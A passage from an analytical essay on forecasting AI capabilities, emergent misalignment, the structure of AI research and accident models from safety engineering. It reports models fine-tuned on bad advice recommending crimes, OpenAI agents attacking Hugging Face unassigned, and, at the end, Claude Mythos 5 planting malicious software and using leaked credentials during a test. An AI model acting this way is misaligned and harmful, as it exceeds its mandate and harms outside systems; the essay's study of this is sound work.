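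The rise in word length is better evidence, but it has the weakness Schaeffer's group described, because a three-letter word counts as correct only if all three letters are right. The experiment does show that what a network produces can change fairly quickly while its error curve stays smooth, even when the network is very small.

### Why averages are easier to predict

METR, the group that investigated the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI model succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. The horizon was still growing exponentially and, as Faisal reported, doubled about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

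METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

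Average performance can improve steadily even when individual abilities appear suddenly. For example, each of 100 tasks might have its own threshold, a model size below which models always fail the task and above which they always solve it. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the number of solved tasks rises in a nearly straight line as models grow, even though performance on each task jumps. A forecaster could use that line to predict roughly how many tasks the next model will solve, but not which ones.

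The slope of the line can also change. From 2019 through 2025, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, which pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for some acceleration. Less than two months later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of capability had sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. No one could have predicted this change by extending the old line.

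The trend also covers only the kind of task that METR can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared projections from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. So a forecast can be accurate about test results and still be inaccurate about what models will do at work.

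### A failure that came from bad code

A better recent example of Gall's rule about failure is what AI researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that had a security flaw. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. "Emergent" here refers to this spread from narrow training to general behavior, not to the model's size.

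Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 questions. One copy, fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The copies fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned.

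Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so a loss of that training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues produced it without supplying any bad answers, by rewarding a reasoning model when its own answers were wrong. After a model was fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

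The share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 40.7 percent in a Llama model with 70 billion weights after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports much smaller effects from harmless data. After fine-tuning on one set of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88 percent). After fine-tuning on crude but harmless preferences about bodily waste, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52 percent). An earlier study had found 4.01 percent after training on deliberately bad code.

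These experiments used different models and questions, and other language models graded the answers, so the gap between 5 and 40 percent may be partly due to method. Training data does not seem to need malicious content to cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real chemistry answers from an online forum. Both the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more.

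Emergent misalignment supports Gall's rule fairly well. Researchers found it by training a model and asking it questions. Wang and colleagues called it surprising because the words describing the training, such as "insecure code", are so different from those describing the result.

### Looking for failures inside the network

If structure does not reveal failures, studying a network's structure is a poor way to make it safe. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reached roughly this conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They consider mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks compute, a mistake in principle for complex systems. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, so any explanation short enough to understand must leave out the unusual cases, which are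 often the dangerous ones.

They also listed methods with disappointing results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, but these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

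A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity inside the first as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a direction, or pattern of activity across many neurons. A month after Hendrycks and Hiscott dismissed the method, Wang and colleagues used it to study emergent misalignment. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused malicious answers. Ten stood out, the strongest of which they called the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behavior.

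In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature caused up to 62 percent of answers to be misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were therefore too quick to dismiss sparse autoencoders. But the results fit fairly well with their advice to study patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. The toxic persona also comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergence, because researchers can use one quantity to help predict and control how a model answers many unrelated questions, without tracking individual weights. This is emergence of the knowledge-in kind, since the pattern seems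 to come from human stories.

Researchers have had less success with circuits, the detailed chains of computation behind an answer. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who traced circuits in one of the company's models in 2025. They were struck by the "massive complexity" behind the model's responses, even in simple contexts, and thought only an overwhelmingly large causal diagram could describe the mechanisms faithfully. These researchers use the method themselves, and their view is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott argued.

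Features also leave out a good deal. Researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on bad financial advice, then tried to correct it with a direction associated with honesty. Its score on a test of honesty rose from 46.2 to as much as 79.4 percent, well above the 56.3 percent it had scored before the fine-tuning. But at least 20 percent of its answers to general questions were still misaligned. A gap like that would rule out a safety guarantee, but a warning system can be useful even if it misses some problems.

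Wang and colleagues propose using the toxic persona as such a warning. In some cases it became more active before their usual tests had found any misaligned answers. But they could look for it only because Betley's group had already discovered the problem. They needed a behavior to measure and questions that brought it out to pick out the features that mattered.

### What researchers can forecast

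Once a failure is known, researchers can forecast part of it. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmful the answer would be afterward. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. In most cases, misalignment also increased as the model fitted its narrow training data more closely. Developers can therefore get some idea before fine-tuning of the risk and of the questions most likely to expose it, but they still have to test the result.

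The safest forecasts of networks' abilities are about average performance across many tasks with checkable answers. These forecasts can hold for months or even years, until something like a new training method changes the pace of improvement. Forecasting a single ability is harder, but may be possible if someone chooses the task in advance and can measure partial success in weaker models.

Forecasts are worst for behaviors that nobody has thought to measure. Emergent misalignment was one such behavior until 2025, and the way OpenAI's agents organized themselves in July 2026 may be another. Gall's rule about failure describes these first encounters well, but it is too pessimistic about failures that researchers already understand. For example, researchers who have located the few critical neurons in a network can predict that switching them off will ruin it.

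## Whether the AI research field is a complex adaptive system

Hendrycks and Woodside did little in their third post to support the claim that the AI research field is a complex system. Their second post, which describes how machine learning research works, contains better evidence in its citation data and its account of how new methods displace old ones, but they didn't present either as a test of complexity.

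Unlike single neurons, researchers easily meet Holland's condition that agents have needs of their own. They need publications, jobs and money for experiments, and they choose projects that conferences are likely to accept and that the available chips can run. Conferences recruit more reviewers as submissions grow, and funders change what they pay for when results disappoint them. Companies set up laboratories when a method looks profitable. As deep learning became promising, Google hired Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton from universities and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, as Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers.

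Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their models, adapt only through the people who make them, and so do chips. People write harder tests when models master the old ones, and chipmakers design for the calculations their customers need most.

### Small leads that grow

Hendrycks and Woodside counted citations to papers from 12 leading conferences. Of the 5,155 papers published in 2016, the top 1 percent received 52.7 percent of the citations, while the bottom half received 2.8 percent. Among the 26,381 researchers who had led at least one paper at these conferences between 2016 and 2020, the top 1 percent received 35.5 percent of the citations to such papers. Researchers differ far less in how many papers they publish, so output can't explain the gap.

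Under *preferential attachment*, whatever already has more tends to get more, which can produce large gaps even between things of equal quality. Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and each new author cites one of them with a probability equal to that paper's share of the citations so far. Each paper has a 1/2 chance of getting the first new citation. The paper that gets it then has two of the three citations, so its chance of getting the next one is 2/3. If it gets that one too, its chance rises to 3/4.

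After 100 new citations, every possible split between the two papers is equally likely, from 100–0 to 0–100, so one of them gets at least 75 about half the time. If each author tossed a fair coin instead, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a million trials.

Hendrycks and Woodside describe a similar feedback loop in careers. A graduate student who has an early success, perhaps by luck, is more likely to get a good position. The position brings better students, more funding and more readers, which make the next success more likely.

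Hendrycks and Woodside thought ability mattered too. To control for seniority, they took researchers who had led their first paper at one of these conferences in 2015, then compared citations to their 2016–2017 papers with citations to their 2018–2020 papers. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, so early citations account for about 30 percent of the variation in later ones. They took this as a sign that success is more than luck, but the correlation can't separate ability from accumulated advantage. An early lead also predicts a later one in the two-paper example, where the papers are equally good by assumption.

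### Luck at the conference gate

Early luck matters more if conferences accept papers partly at random. The second post cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. According to the post, each committee rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5 percent.

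Both numbers match those in *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), a blog post written just after the results came out. Price assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5 percent of the papers, or about 37. The organizers later published the actual counts in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Of the 166 papers both committees judged, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. So each committee rejected about half of the other's choices, while committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rates would have rejected about 74 percent. Because the sample of accepted papers was small, Cortes and Lawrence put the true rejection rate between 38 and 62 percent.

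A larger experiment in 2021 had nearly the same result. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. On average, each rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, to 9,122, yet the reviewing was about as consistent as before. This is a small exception to Gall's rule that an enlarged system doesn't behave like the original. The committees agreed much less about which papers to select for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

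Cortes and Lawrence also followed up on the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the relation was weak but detectable, so reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than important ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A rejected paper can still become influential because its authors can publish it elsewhere, which limits how far the effects of one unlucky decision can spread.

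This randomness is disorder in Wiesner and Ladyman's sense, which is one of their conditions for complexity. Cortes and Lawrence point out that it may also be useful, because if reviewers all made the same mistakes, they would reject the same kind of paper every time.

### How one agency redirected the field

A system shows *path dependence* when its present state depends on the order of past events, so an early accident can determine which of several good options wins. Koch and Peterson find path dependence in the history of benchmarks.

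From the 1960s until the 1980s, the US military research agency DARPA gave millions of dollars to a small group of leading AI researchers and asked for little in return. Some of its program managers couldn't judge the work themselves, so they went by how nervous a speaker looked in front of colleagues. By the mid-1980s, AI had failed to deliver what its promoters had promised, and funding became scarce.

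In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed a competition. Researchers would submit programs, DARPA would test them on data they had never seen, and the most accurate program would win the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987, on speech recognition. A statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, which surprised everyone involved. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical program won easily. Linguists had dismissed its method, which dated from the 1960s, as "dumb engineering".

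Competitions of this kind spread to other subjects, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences. For about 25 years, several families of methods took turns achieving the best scores. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to recognize objects in photographs, with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any rival. From 2013, the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while work on other methods stagnated.

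Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop. A researcher who needs a record score to get published does best to make a small change to the method that currently holds the record. Each such change strengthens that method and gives the next researcher more reason to choose it, much as highly cited papers tend to attract more citations.

This history suggests that a single intervention can greatly change a complex field, even if the actor behind it can't choose the outcome. With a small budget for speech research, DARPA changed what AI researchers counted as progress, and most of the field reorganized around the new standard. DARPA was unusually well placed to do this because it was the main funder and researchers had few alternatives. The effects also depended on faster computers and larger datasets, which came later. Nobody at DARPA was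 trying to create a field dominated by huge neural networks.

### How chips pick winners

Chips make an established method harder to abandon. In the essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including the backward calculation of errors used in training. But ordinary processors run instructions largely one at a time, while a deep network needs enormous numbers of multiplications that can run side by side. Chips designed for video game graphics happened to be good at this kind of parallel work, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train networks. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores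 to classify images of cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

The success of neural networks then changed how chips were designed. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers favor calculations that they expect customers to need for years. They now optimize for the multiplications in neural networks, which makes the dominant method cheaper and leaves unusual ideas further behind. For example, capsule networks, a different design for recognizing images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialized chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where chips built for the Transformer, the standard design for language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

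Researchers can also influence hardware to some extent. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, because such software helps create a market for it.

It is hard to say how much hardware has mattered. Researchers can retrain a network with different settings, but they can't rerun the 1990s with different chips, and Hooker accepts that this limits the evidence. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on any hardware. The early history of neural networks is stronger evidence that hardware mattered, because nearly the same design did poorly on one kind of chip and very well on another.

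### What survives a new method

Hendrycks and Woodside borrow the economists' term *creative destruction* for periods when a better method quickly replaces older ones. They write that language research from before 2018, when Google introduced its BERT model, was almost entirely irrelevant by 2022, and that most image analysis techniques from before AlexNet had almost no influence. Researchers' skills also lost value. Most leaders in the older, more mathematical methods switched to deep learning, but few remained leaders.

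Datasets, research communities and attitudes to safety tend to outlast techniques. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be useful, but could have built a lasting dataset or recruited students who would be professors by 2022. ImageNet, the dataset that supplied the photographs for the 2012 contest, remained a standard test long after the methods that AlexNet defeated had disappeared.

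Wiesner and Ladyman's list of features of complex systems includes robustness of order, in which a pattern outlasts the parts that make it up, as a beehive outlives its workers. Progress in AI research can be robust in this way, which is a good sign that the field is complex. In object detection, where a program has to find and label the things in a picture, deep learning replaced the old methods, but progress mostly continued at the earlier rate.

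Still, the destruction is incomplete. AlexNet had nearly the same layout as a network LeCun built in 1989, but with 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. The statistical program that won DARPA's contest was also an old idea. A method can fall out of use for decades and return when the chips or the tests change, so a safety technique that looks obsolete may still be useful. The pace of destruction also varies. Koch and Peterson found essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017, when the Transformer arrived, and 2021, so a safety researcher who chose to work on methods for Transformers in 2017 would have chosen well.

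### An objection about theory

In a comment on the second post, Morgan Rogers complained that it described the research community at great length without saying how to influence it. Rogers asked, for instance, how knowing about the turnover of PhD students would help anyone make AI safer. Rogers also found it ironic that the longest post in a series on safety was about making AI more capable.

Woodside replied that capability research is the best place to learn which approaches work on neural networks, because there is far more of it than safety research. Mathematical theory had contributed little to capability, so he thought it was unlikely to contribute much to safety. Rogers answered that theory had guided the field for decades and had lost its place because automated learning produced more capable systems, which is weak evidence about safety, since safety may require giving up some capability.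 Rogers added that researchers had used theory to predict some failures of AI systems before anyone saw them in practice.

The history of benchmarks and chips supports Rogers here. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in the second post that which approach wins depends on the problem, not the researcher. If the field is path dependent, it also depends on the benchmarks and hardware. When a benchmark measures only accuracy, a method that is slightly less accurate but much easier to understand earns no credit for being easier to understand. Theory's poor record in such contests is weak evidence about its value for safety, although it doesn't follow that theory would succeed.

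Hendrycks and Woodside have a better answer on practical advice. The third post draws several recommendations from the second. For example, it recommends that safety researchers define problems with clear measures of success, because the field makes rapid progress on such problems.

### A field with a few large players

Most of this evidence dates from before 2022, when academic researchers had more influence and companies published more of their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models, and that a small number of organizations increasingly dominate the development of the most capable ones. Almost all the computing power behind these models comes from chips made by a single manufacturer in Taiwan.

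These organizations also increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford report. In October 2026, Stan relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026).

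Some research may never leave the companies that produce it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the story, adds that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones.

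Control is still decentralized in academia, where thousands of researchers choose their own topics and no one coordinates them. At the frontier, however, the leaders of a few companies decide what large teams work on and how to use most of the computing power. If disorder means decentralized control, as proposed in the Alignment Forum essay, the frontier meets that condition much less well than the field as a whole did in 2014 or 2021.

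The frontier is still adaptive, because the companies watch each other closely. When Microsoft saw that its own research laboratory was falling behind, for example, it invested billions of dollars in outside companies, including OpenAI. But a system with a few large participants behaves differently from one with thousands of small ones. Preferential attachment produces fairly regular patterns across 5,000 papers, and one author's unusual decision hardly affects them, whereas such a decision by one of five companies could change the frontier's course.

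Secrecy may also make the frontier more like one of Simon's nearly decomposable systems, with each company like a room in his building. If companies stop publishing methods, ideas travel between them mainly through employees who change jobs and through released products. Outsiders could then study each company on its own over short periods, if it gave them access.

AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research. Parekh describes a research run inside a laboratory that lasts 36 hours and uses 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which costs about $1,250 at list prices. A company that can buy research by the hour is limited mainly by its supply of chips, which favors the companies that already have the most chips. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, which would remove the protection that Cortes and Lawrence saw in reviewers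 who make different ones.

Owning automated researchers doesn't guarantee control over them, however. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not assigned them to do so. Automation could therefore concentrate ownership of AI research while making the research less predictable.

### Whether fewer players make the field easier to steer

Hendrycks and Woodside expected some of this concentration. They wrote in 2022 that experiments on the most advanced systems would become extremely expensive and that very few people would set the direction of that research. They concluded that safety advocates should win over leading researchers and train new ones who already cared about safety.

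Concentration also strengthens the case for direct intervention. A rule that covers five companies now reaches most frontier AI research, whereas in 2014 it would have had to cover hundreds of university groups. DARPA had influence because researchers depended on its money, and today they depend similarly on chips from one manufacturer. Grants alone no longer give governments that kind of influence. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

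But AI research has more than one center to steer. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers also rose, from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. If one government slows its own companies, those in the other country may respond by catching up or by slowing down too, and it is hard to predict which.

Secrecy also makes interventions harder to evaluate. Anyone could tell from the scores whether DARPA's contests were working, but a regulator who imposes a safety rule on a company that discloses little may not find out whether the company has changed its research or only its paperwork. Requiring disclosure first would make later interventions easier to judge, and a government could begin with the cooperation of only a few companies.

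## Contributing factors instead of a root cause

The third step of the 2022 argument is that outcomes in complex systems have no root cause. This idea comes from safety engineering, where investigators have argued for decades about how to explain plane crashes, explosions and reactor accidents.

### From dominoes to systems

In the first half of the twentieth century, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, compared the sequence leading to an injury to five falling dominoes. A worker's background came first, then a personal fault, then an unsafe act or a dangerous machine, then the accident and finally the injury. Removing the third domino would keep the last two standing, so Heinrich told employers to concentrate on unsafe acts and dangerous machines.

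Later methods kept the idea of a sequence. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from a bad outcome, such as a pump that delivers no water, and works backward through everything that could cause it. In the Swiss cheese model, each defense is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), accepted that chain-of-events models work well for accidents caused by broken parts and for fairly simple systems. Her main objection was that a chain of events has no natural beginning. An investigator can always ask what came before, so the "root cause" is the place where the investigator stopped. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they find a person to blame.

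Leveson's best example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to fly toward a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R, but the flight computer used R for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the error. Among them are that the crew was in a hurry and skipped the usual cross-check, that the printed chart and the computer used different names for the beacon, and that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate names. Each explanation is logically sufficient to link the events, so which one an investigator chooses may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

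Even a correctly identified trigger may not explain why an accident happened. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a worker left out a disk while washing pipes, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. The company had already turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. A similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before. Leveson concludes that if the disk had been in place, something else would have set off an accident.

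Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, apparently because sensors in its legs registered a landing when the legs unfolded, and the software then shut off the engines.

### Whether good management can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, a line that the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes as typical of his view. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies technologies by their interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and operators get only indirect or ambiguous signs of it. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time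 to intervene.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent professor's class. Railways are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in fairly simple ways. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he expected them to happen sooner or later, however well people ran the systems.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies this scheme to AI. It describes AI systems as highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. Groups of agents are now tightly coupled. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one discovery quickly redirected hundreds of agents.

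Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants that had very few accidents, and attributed the low accident rates to how people there worked, such as by reporting near misses. They called these organizations *high reliability organizations*.

Hendrycks collects the main replies in his textbook. Operators in these organizations understand their technology almost completely and have used it in much the same way for decades. Safety is also part of what an airline sells, whereas in many other businesses it competes with the main goal. Some of the examples may also be loosely coupled, since air traffic controllers leave spare time between landings. The first reply is the strongest objection to copying the methods in an AI company, where nobody fully understands the models and the technology changes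 within months.

The two camps disagree about whether a near miss shows that an organization was lucky or that its defenses worked. Hendrycks calls the debate unsettled. It is hard to settle partly because Perrow's theory predicts an accident "sooner or later", with no deadline, so an accident confirms the theory but a long safe period doesn't refute it.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticized both camps for using narrow definitions and confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, as the lander's sensors did. A related paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, is less pessimistic than Perrow about design. Engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but a single design decision, such as replacing a dangerous material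 with a harmless one, can sometimes rule out a whole class of accidents.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's own theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts with safety constraints, such as "the pressure in this reactor must never exceed a certain value". A controller, which can be a person or a program, keeps a model of the reactor's state, gives commands based on that model and corrects it from feedback. An accident happens when this loop fails to enforce the constraint. For example, a gauge may be wrong, or the operator may believe that a valve is open when it is closed.

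The same kind of loop exists higher up. Managers give operators procedures and receive reports from them, and regulators do much the same with companies. If the reports stop or managers ignore them, the constraint weakens even though nothing in the reactor has changed.

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), divides causes into three levels: the events that led directly to the loss, the conditions behind those events, and the systemic reasons for those conditions. In the Texas City refinery explosion, the alarms and level sensors that didn't work belong to the lower levels. The systemic causes included postponed maintenance, audits that identified serious risks but led to no action, and a culture that discouraged staff from reporting problems. Leveson expects addressing systemic causes to do the most good, because the same weaknesses contribute to many different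 accidents.

STAMP explains such cases well, but there is less evidence that it prevents new ones. In her *UMich Aero Lecture*, Leveson said that controlled studies had found more possible causes of accidents with the new method than with older ones. Her 2026 paper says that scientific evaluations of the new tools "are beginning". Finding more possible causes is useful, but it doesn't show that the accident rate falls, and this evidence comes from the person who developed the method.

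Leveson also warned that an accident model filters what investigators notice. Her warning applies to STAMP too. An investigator who looks for management failures at every level will almost always find some, because organizations that have never had an accident also have such failures.

Critics of chain models also disagree about what should replace them. Erik Hollnagel's "Safety-II" approach emphasizes why work usually goes right, and *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) disputes it at length. Hendrycks and Woodside overstated the change when they wrote in 2022 that complex systems theory had supplanted root-cause analysis in many industries. Four years later, Leveson wrote that most safety engineering tools were 50 to 70 years old, and presented her own as an extension of the old assumptions.

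### More than 100 percent of the blame

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman defined contributing factors more exactly. A *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, which may share components.

Suppose that each year lung cancer kills 10 of every 100,000 workers who neither smoke nor handle asbestos. It kills 50 of those who only handle asbestos, 100 of those who only smoke, and 600 of those who do both. If the last group had never smoked, 50 would have died instead of 600, so smoking accounts for 550 deaths, or 92 percent. If they had never handled asbestos, 100 would have died, so asbestos accounts for 500 deaths, or 83 percent, and the two shares add up to 175 percent.

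On the simplest breakdown, 10 of the 600 deaths needed neither exposure, 40 needed only asbestos, 90 needed only smoking and 460 needed both. Avoiding either exposure would have prevented those 460 deaths, so they count toward both shares, and the shares can correctly add up to more than 100%. Avoiding both exposures would have prevented 590 deaths, with the 460 counted once.

When causes interact, there is no correct way to divide 100 percent of the blame among them. An investigator can reasonably ask how much harm would disappear if one factor changed, but the answers for different factors need not add up to the total harm.

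This supports the third step of the 2022 argument, but it doesn't lead directly to the fourth, that no single intervention secures safety. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Each deserves 100 percent of the blame, for a total of 300 percent, and removing any one of them prevents the fire. When causes have to act together, people have more places to intervene. A single measure fails when several causes are each sufficient and share no component that can be removed. This was the situation at Bhopal on the day of the leak, when many different slips could have set off an accident.

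Hendrycks and Woodside therefore also need to claim that an AI catastrophe could happen in several ways that share no component people can remove. But all such catastrophes share one component, a sufficiently capable AI system. Perrow thought that society should abandon some technologies because their risks outweigh their benefits. Bianchi and colleagues rule this out for AI because they consider it too entangled with the economy to stop. So the claim that "no single intervention" would work depends partly on what people are willing to give up.

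### Direct and diffuse factors

Rothman's account also explains the smoking example in the 2022 post. Some smokers get cancer through a sufficient cause that includes smoking and others through one that doesn't. A doctor often can't tell which happened in a particular patient, but statistics from a large population show that smoking contributes to cancer.

The price of cigarettes is a better example of a diffuse factor than smoking. Price acts through the choices of millions of people, while smoking has a fairly short causal chain, in which the smoke damages the smoker's own lungs. Hendrycks gives another example in the textbook. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded event, the organizer can ask the clumsy ones to be careful or book a bigger room. Crowding makes every spill more likely, even though it may not explain any particular one.

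The 2022 post lists 14 factors of this broad kind, which Hendrycks and Woodside compiled from Perrow, Leveson and other safety researchers. They fall into six groups:

| Group | Factors that affect the risk |
|---|---|
| Outside pressure | laws and other rules; pressure from the public and powerful people; competitors with lower standards |
| Pressure inside the organization | demands to deliver quickly; rewards for speed or punishment of whistleblowers |
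| Resources | the safety team's budget and computing power; the size of the team; the cost of safety mechanisms |
| Vigilance | fatigue from false alarms; cuts in inspection and maintenance |
| Design | too few layers of defense; no backups; no way to fail gracefully |
| Culture | the general attitude to safety |

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) added the awareness and prudence of leaders to the list of factors, and repeated the 2022 post's complaint about demands for direct impact. But a link between a research project and a failure can be indirect and still be specific. For example, a researcher could predict that a cheaper monitoring tool will lead more companies to monitor their models, and someone could later check whether it did.

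Some items on the list have less support than others, even among the people it draws on. For example, the list includes "lack of redundancy", but backups can also cause problems. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, one as a backup for the other. All the software problems in flight testing came from the extra program that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Perrow's followers also warn that backups add complexity. Engineers have to know the particular system to tell whether adding a backup would make it safer.

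### When Claude entered real systems

In September Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

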